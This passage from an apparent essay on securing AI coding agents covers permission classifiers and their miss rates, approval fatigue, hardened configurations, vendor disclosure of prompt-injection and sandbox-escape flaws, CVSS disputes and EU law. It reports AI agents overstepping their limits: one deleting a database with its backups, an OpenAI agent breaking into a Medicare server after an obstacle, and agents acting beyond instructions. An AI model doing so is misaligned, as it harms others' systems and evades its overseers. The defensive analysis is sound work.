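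A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision on each action, and the checker reasons only about the actions the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the complete system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 simulated data thefts and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

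Anthropic has since improved the check. After a two-week pilot with the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 7% of attacks built to defeat it, down from 12% (Anthropic).

In the design Anthropic describes, edits inside the project folder skip the check because developers can review them in version control. This leaves a gap for infrastructure, since a malicious line in a Terraform file would go straight to the pull request. The check would apply if the agent then tried to run Terraform itself.

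### Limiting damage that is hard to undo

The last group of defences assumes that the attacker controls the agent and that the agent has used every permission it has.

| Defence | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected branch | An agent merging its own code | Hostile code that a reviewer approves | Every change waits for a reviewer |
| Human-approved infrastructure plan | Deletions and new permissions that nobody wanted | Changes the approver overlooks | Slower deployments |
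| Deletion lock | Removal of a database in one step | Theft, and changes to the records inside | An extra step for legitimate removals |
| Backups the agent can't reach | Permanent loss of data | Theft, and the loss of recent changes | Storage, and regular practice at restoring |

Each of these defences works only if the agent can't switch it off. A deletion lock does little if the role that deletes databases can also remove the lock. Backups need to be stored in a separate account with separate credentials, or one call can delete them along with the database, as happened at PocketOS.

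An approval also has to apply to the action that runs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work showing that the approved action and the one that runs can differ. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later apply that exact file, so the plan can't change between approval and deployment.

### Approval fatigue

Protected branches and approved plans depend on the reviewer paying attention. People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

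The best measurement of how often people refuse dangerous commands comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

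Auto mode let through only six of the commands that the testers refused. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells auto mode. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than in their own projects. But only a very large bias could explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

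Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but 5% of active users of the terminal version had also created a rule that allows any shell command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

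In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or deadlines more than trust in the agent. A harness that treats past approvals as a sign of what the user wants could widen permissions for the wrong reason.

Asking for approval less often, and about larger decisions, probably works better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those plans are probably rejected for their approach and not for safety, but the rejections show that people read plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most products do the opposite, asking users to approve one raw command at a time and giving very little information about it. A command may also look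 harmless on its own when the whole sequence is dangerous.

### A configuration for reviewing outside contributions

Suppose the online shop wants an agent to review pull requests from strangers in its public repository. This arrangement follows GitHub's design, with some additions:

1. **Start.** The job uses the workflow and instruction files from the main branch. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* notes that Agentic Workflows ignore pull requests from forks by default, so the shop has to allow them deliberately. The trigger must supply the model's key, which the workflow passes only to the proxy.
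2. **Input.** The agent receives the description and the changed code as text. The harness withholds images, and a separate scanner reports any picture that contains instructions.
3. **Work.** The agent runs in a container with no secrets, read-only access to this one repository and no network connection except to the proxy and its GitHub tools. It doesn't run the contributor's code. The tests run in another job, which has no secrets either.
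4. **Output.** The agent can stage one comment and choose labels from a fixed list. Other software removes links and anything resembling a secret, and a separate job publishes the result.
5. **Decision.** The agent's opinion doesn't count towards the approvals that the protected branch requires. A person reads the code and merges it.

An instruction to reveal a token fails because the agent has none. A Ghostcommit-style image never reaches the model, and the agent reviews a new instruction file in the pull request as text and doesn't follow it. The shop also sets a spending limit for each run, because a very long description could make a run expensive.

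An attacker can still persuade the agent to overlook a flaw. A misleading description got past the combined defences in GitInject, and none of the limits above would prevent that. The shop should still read the code when the agent's review is favourable. The shop also loses some convenience, because the agent can't run the tests or look at a contributor's screenshot.

### A configuration for provisioning infrastructure

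The agent that builds the shop's new private network needs a different arrangement. It has to read the contractor's diagram, so the shop can't simply remove images. Instead, it keeps the agent away from the cloud account:

1. **Write.** The agent edits Terraform files on its own branch, in a sandbox with no cloud login and no access to the state file.
2. **Plan.** A person looks over the files, because planning can itself run code. A separate job then creates and saves the plan, using approved plug-ins and a short-lived role that can read the settings it needs but change nothing.
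3. **Check.** Software searches the plan for any deletion or replacement of stored data, any rule that admits every internet address and any new or wider permission. It lists these at the top of the approval request.
4. **Approve.** Someone other than the developer who requested the change reads that list and approves the saved plan.
5. **Apply.** Another job applies exactly that plan with a role that expires within the hour. The role can't create administrators, remove deletion locks or reach the backups, which are in a separate account.

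If the contractor's diagram contains the malicious note from the earlier example, the open firewall rule and the outsider's administrator role both appear at the top of the request, so the approver doesn't have to find them among 40 resources. If the approver misses them, the job that applies the changes still can't create the administrator role, because it doesn't have permission. The firewall rule would go through, leaving the database's password as the main protection.

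Applying the plan to a test account first would catch ordinary mistakes but not the malicious firewall rule, because the rule works without errors. The shop also has to handle legitimate changes to administrator roles by hand, and deployments will sometimes wait for an approver. Someone has to maintain the automatic checks too, since a new cloud service can bring risky settings that none of them cover.

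## Who is responsible: vendors, deploying organisations, standards and law

In both configurations, the shop has to do most of the work itself. It must choose the triggers, limit the roles, read the plans and keep the backups out of reach. But it can't retrain the model or see every default in the harness. When an attack succeeds, as many as four parties may have contributed to it, and they often disagree about who should have stopped it.

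### What each party controls

| Party | What it controls | Example of a failure on its side |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How readily the model follows an injected instruction | The model obeys a sentence in a stranger's bug report |
| Harness vendor | Which files count as instructions, and which tools run without approval | Gemini CLI ignored the finer limits in a project's list of permitted commands |
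| Code platform | Which events start a job, and which secrets the job receives | An issue contains text that the agent receives but the maintainer can't see |
| Deploying organisation | Triggers, credentials, network access and review | Cline let its triage job share a cache with its release job |

One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic develops both Claude and Claude Code, and GitHub runs the platform and sells the Copilot agent. The shop can change only what is in the last row. For everything else, it needs the other parties to fix their flaws and announce the fixes.

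### Bounties without public warnings

After the Comment and Control attacks, the vendors chose which problems to fix and told the public very little. Anthropic, Google and GitHub confirmed Guan's findings and paid rewards of $100, $1,337 and $500 respectively, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. None published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, the public number that lets scanning software recognise an affected version (The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*).

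Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. Guan showed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid a $100 reward, which is small for a critical flaw. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that Anthropic's bounty programme treats agent tools separately from model safety. GitHub first called the Copilot finding a known issue that it could not reproduce. It paid a reward in March and classified the problem as a known architectural limitation.

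Guan published in April 2026, about five months after Anthropic's payment. In the meantime, projects using the review tool had no advisory to read or CVE to scan for. Guan's main complaint is that people on older versions may never learn they are exposed. Some of them are careful users who pinned the tool to an exact version, which is standard advice for guarding against hostile updates.

The lack of a complete fix partly explains the vendors' silence, since an advisory normally names the version that fixes the flaw. Google added warnings to its agent's standing instructions but left the agent's tools unchanged, and Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool still worked in principle. According to The Next Web, the industry also has no established framework for disclosing flaws of this kind. But an incomplete fix is a reason to warn users, because they then have to protect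 themselves. Anthropic did add security advice to its documentation, but this helps only people who reread it.

Vendors have issued CVEs for other agent flaws, including the Hugging Face flaw in Claude Code and the configuration-file flaw in Gemini CLI. Both were specific errors in the harness that a new version could correct. Vendors may be more willing to issue a CVE for that kind of error than for a model following instructions it should have ignored.

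### One flaw with three severity scores

Organisations can disagree about how serious a flaw is even after it has a CVE. The Hugging Face flaw, CVE-2026-54316, let an attacker's instruction send data out of Claude Code through a website the tool had pre-approved. Three organisations scored it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts answers to fixed questions into a number from 0 to 10. The official MITRE record, which refers to Anthropic's advisory, lists a score of 6.0. WatchStack, a vulnerability-tracking site, shows a score of 9.1 from the US National Vulnerability Database. GitLab lists it at 6.5.

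| Scorer | CVSS version | Does a user have to do anything? | Can the attacker alter data? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's advisory | 4.0 | Yes, but only ordinary use | No | 6.0 (medium) |
| US database | 3.1 | No | Yes | 9.1 (critical) |
| GitLab | 3.1 | Yes | No | 6.5 (medium) |

The two versions of CVSS use different formulas, but that explains little of the gap, because GitLab used the same version as the US database. For a flaw confined to one system, version 3.1 adds two quantities and rounds the sum up to one decimal place:

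**Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]**

**Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI**

C, I and A are the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, each 0.56 if the effect is high and 0 if there is none. AV, AC and PR describe how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, and both scorers gave them the same values (0.85, 0.77 and 0.85). UI is 0.62 if a user has to do something and 0.85 if not.

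GitLab's answers give 3.60 + 2.84, which rounds up to 6.5. Changing only the answer about the user raises the score to 7.5, and also changing the answer about altering data raises it to 9.1. So the first disagreement accounts for about 1.0 of the 2.6-point gap and the second for about 1.6.

Each set of answers to the CVSS questions fits some way of using the product. On a laptop, a developer has to start Claude Code and have it read hostile content. In a pipeline open to strangers, an attacker only has to open an issue. The flaw itself only leaks data, but a leaked token may let the attacker change code. CVSS is built on the assumption that a product has one answer to each question, but for an agent the answers depend on who can start it and what it can reach.

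CISA judged the technical impact "partial" and the attack not automatable, which is closer to the lower scores. I would still act on the 9.1 score for the shop's public repository, as would any team whose agent responds to strangers.

 The choice has practical consequences, because many companies patch critical flaws within days and leave medium ones for a later update.

A published CVE number also helps users find out which vendors have yet to patch. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* states that OpenShift Dev Spaces, the company's product for online programming workspaces, includes Claude Code 2.1.138. Anthropic fixed the flaw in 2.1.163, but Red Hat lists its own fix as deferred. Red Hat's customers can at least see this and switch the tool off, but users of the Comment and Control tools had no comparable record to consult.

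### The case for calling it configuration

Vendors sometimes answer a report by saying that the product works as designed. This argument is strongest for instruction files, because a harness has to take guidance from somewhere and developers already accept that some project files control what their machines do. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, compares AGENTS.md to a Makefile, a file of build commands. Running a stranger's Makefile means running their code, and few people would call that a flaw in the build tool. OpenAI left Codex unchanged after NVIDIA's report, which implies a similar view, that loading AGENTS.md is intended behaviour and the compromised dependency is the real problem.

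Another argument is that a universal standard shouldn't restrict what developers can run. The security company OX Security reported that an attacker's website could make a coding assistant add a dangerous command to its own MCP settings. One editor, Windsurf, applied the change and ran the command without any click from the developer. Anthropic, LangChain and Microsoft gave this argument when they replied that the behaviour was expected, as TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* (2026) reports.

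The deploying organisation also knows which of its tokens can publish a release and who may edit its workflows, which the vendor can't know. Most of the precautions NVIDIA recommends are for that organisation to carry out.

### The case for calling it a product flaw

A build tool runs a Makefile when the developer asks for a build, but Waizman found that Codex, in its non-interactive mode, carried out instructions in AGENTS.md before starting on the user's request. This weakens the Makefile comparison, because a developer who asks for a summary of a project hasn't asked to run anything.

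Vendors' behaviour also undermines the configuration argument. Novee's attacks worked on the vendors' own repositories, and a small company is unlikely to configure the tools safely if the companies that wrote them couldn't. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that OpenAI then separated the stages of its workflow and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. This is consistent with treating the file as trusted configuration everywhere else only if a project can guarantee that no outsider, dependency or earlier agent run has written to it, and most projects can't.

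A vendor's warning doesn't settle who is responsible. Anthropic deserves credit for stating that Claude Code Security Review was "not hardened against prompt injection". But the tool exists to inspect other people's code for security problems, so hostile input is part of its normal use.

Vendors don't apply a consistent standard to sandbox escapes. Pillar Security found that agents in four products could escape their sandboxes by writing a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google downgraded the two findings about its products, while other vendors released patches.

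A fair way to divide responsibility is to ask whether the deployer could have seen and changed the setting that allowed the attack. No project could have known from its list of allowed tools that Claude Code would fetch any page on Hugging Face, so Anthropic was responsible for that flaw. Google was likewise responsible when Gemini CLI ignored a project's restrictions. A team is responsible if it lets anyone start its agent despite a clear warning, or if it gives a triage job a route to its release credentials, as Cline did until Khan publicly disclosed the problem.

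Even when the harness works correctly, the model may follow an instruction it should have ignored. No vendor can yet rule this out, so the deployer has to plan for it. But only the vendor can measure the failure rate across many customers, and it should publish that rate in enough detail for deployers to use.

### What official guidance asks for

The most direct official advice appeared on 1 May 2026, when CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out an agent that can apply Terraform to a production account, and probably one that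 shares a runner with release credentials, but many companies already use agents well beyond these limits.

The guidance recommends strict least privilege and warns against checking an agent's rights only once, at start-up. In one of its scenarios, a company lets an agent handle contracts and payments, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses inherits all of the agent's rights. Ordinary logging isn't enough in this case because every fraudulent payment is recorded under the trusted agent's name, which makes the records look legitimate and delays detection. A log of a coding agent's actions therefore needs to include what the agent had read beforehand. Otherwise, an investigator will see a valid push to a branch and nothing suspicious.

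Images receive much less attention. The guidance illustrates prompt injection with phishing emails and web search results. It also warns about adversarial examples, inputs constructed to make a model misclassify something, which could include images with altered pixels. But it offers little help to a team deciding whether to let its agent open PNG files.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The first three entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privilege. OWASP recommends minimal permissions for tools, human approval for high-impact actions, and logging that makes unusual behaviour visible. Its older list for language model applications covers images more explicitly. The prompt injection entry in that list includes a scenario in which an attacker hides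 an instruction in a picture that accompanies harmless text.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information about agent security, including how to constrain and monitor an agent's access (NIST, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that security concerns are holding back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

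None of these documents is binding, but contracts can require compliance with them. The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's work on agent standards may influence procurement requirements, checks on suppliers and perhaps the expectations of financial and other regulators. A large customer's contract may forbid behaviour that the vendor calls intended.

### What European law requires, and from when

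The European Union has three laws that could shift some of this responsibility to vendors. Several of their main duties have not started yet.

| Law | Duty most relevant to coding agents | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Secure default settings, and public disclosure of fixed vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027 |
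| Revised Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective software | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models manage serious risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Cybersecurity, logging and human oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

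Under Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe incidents, which include the introduction of malicious code into a product. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These duties apply from 11 September 2026. Had they been in force at the time, they would probably have applied to the Cline compromise. They would not have applied to Comment and Control, because only researchers are known to have used those attacks.

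The duties that start in December 2027 are more relevant to the disclosure dispute. Once a manufacturer has released a security update, it will have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity and the affected versions. Quiet fixes like those after Comment and Control would then be hard to defend. Two other provisions weaken the "by design" reply. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, whether or not the manufacturer intended the behaviour, and it requires products to have secure default settings.

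The Act covers software that people install, such as a terminal agent or an editor extension. It also covers remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the software needs to function. It doesn't cover every purely online service, so whether it applies to a hosted agent is less certain. Courts and regulators have yet to decide how the Act treats a harness that relies on another company's model.

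The revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. Cybersecurity counts in deciding whether a product is defective, and a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured person because an attacker also contributed to the harm. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to private property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Someone whose agent deleted the family photos might have a case, but an online shop that lost its customer database would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

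**AI Act.** A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to the two dates in the table, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Most coding agents will not count as high-risk, because the Act defines that category by use, such as recruitment or safety functions in critical infrastructure. An agent that controls safety systems for an electricity supplier could count as high-risk. Its provider would then have to protect it against inputs designed to make the model fail, which could include malicious images. The organisation using the agent would have to keep its logs for at least six months.

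Deployers already have duties of their own. If an agent leaks the personal data of a shop's European customers, the General Data Protection Regulation normally requires the shop to notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This applies whether the leak began with an employee, an ordinary bug or an instruction in a screenshot.

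### The Medicare portal breach

These reporting rules all assume that the organisation that must report an incident knows about it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and obtained public and non-public files, but the government didn't find out for almost three months (Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

As far as the published record shows, this was not a prompt injection case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament, mentions no injected instruction and no image. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the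 Medicare server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. Like the agent at PocketOS, it responded to an obstacle by doing something nobody had authorised.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
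| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. The direct harm therefore seems to have been limited, but Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the incident (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

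The delay had several causes. OpenAI found the incident only through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, so it may not have known for up to 54 days. After recording the incident internally, it took at least 29 more days to send an email. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". Staff found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

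A 24-hour deadline like Europe's would have brought the email forward by about four weeks, but it would not have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner. The deadline might not have applied, because the Cyber Resilience Act deals with attacks on a manufacturer's own product, and here the manufacturer's agent attacked someone else's server. Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of the personal information they hold, but OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached any personal information.

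The joint guidance on agents, which Australia's cybersecurity agency had helped to write seven weeks earlier, couldn't have helped Services Australia much either, because it advises organisations that build or use agents and Services Australia had done neither in this case. The breach has strengthened the government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. To close this gap, such a law would have to require companies to monitor what their agents do to other people's systems and report it by a set deadline.
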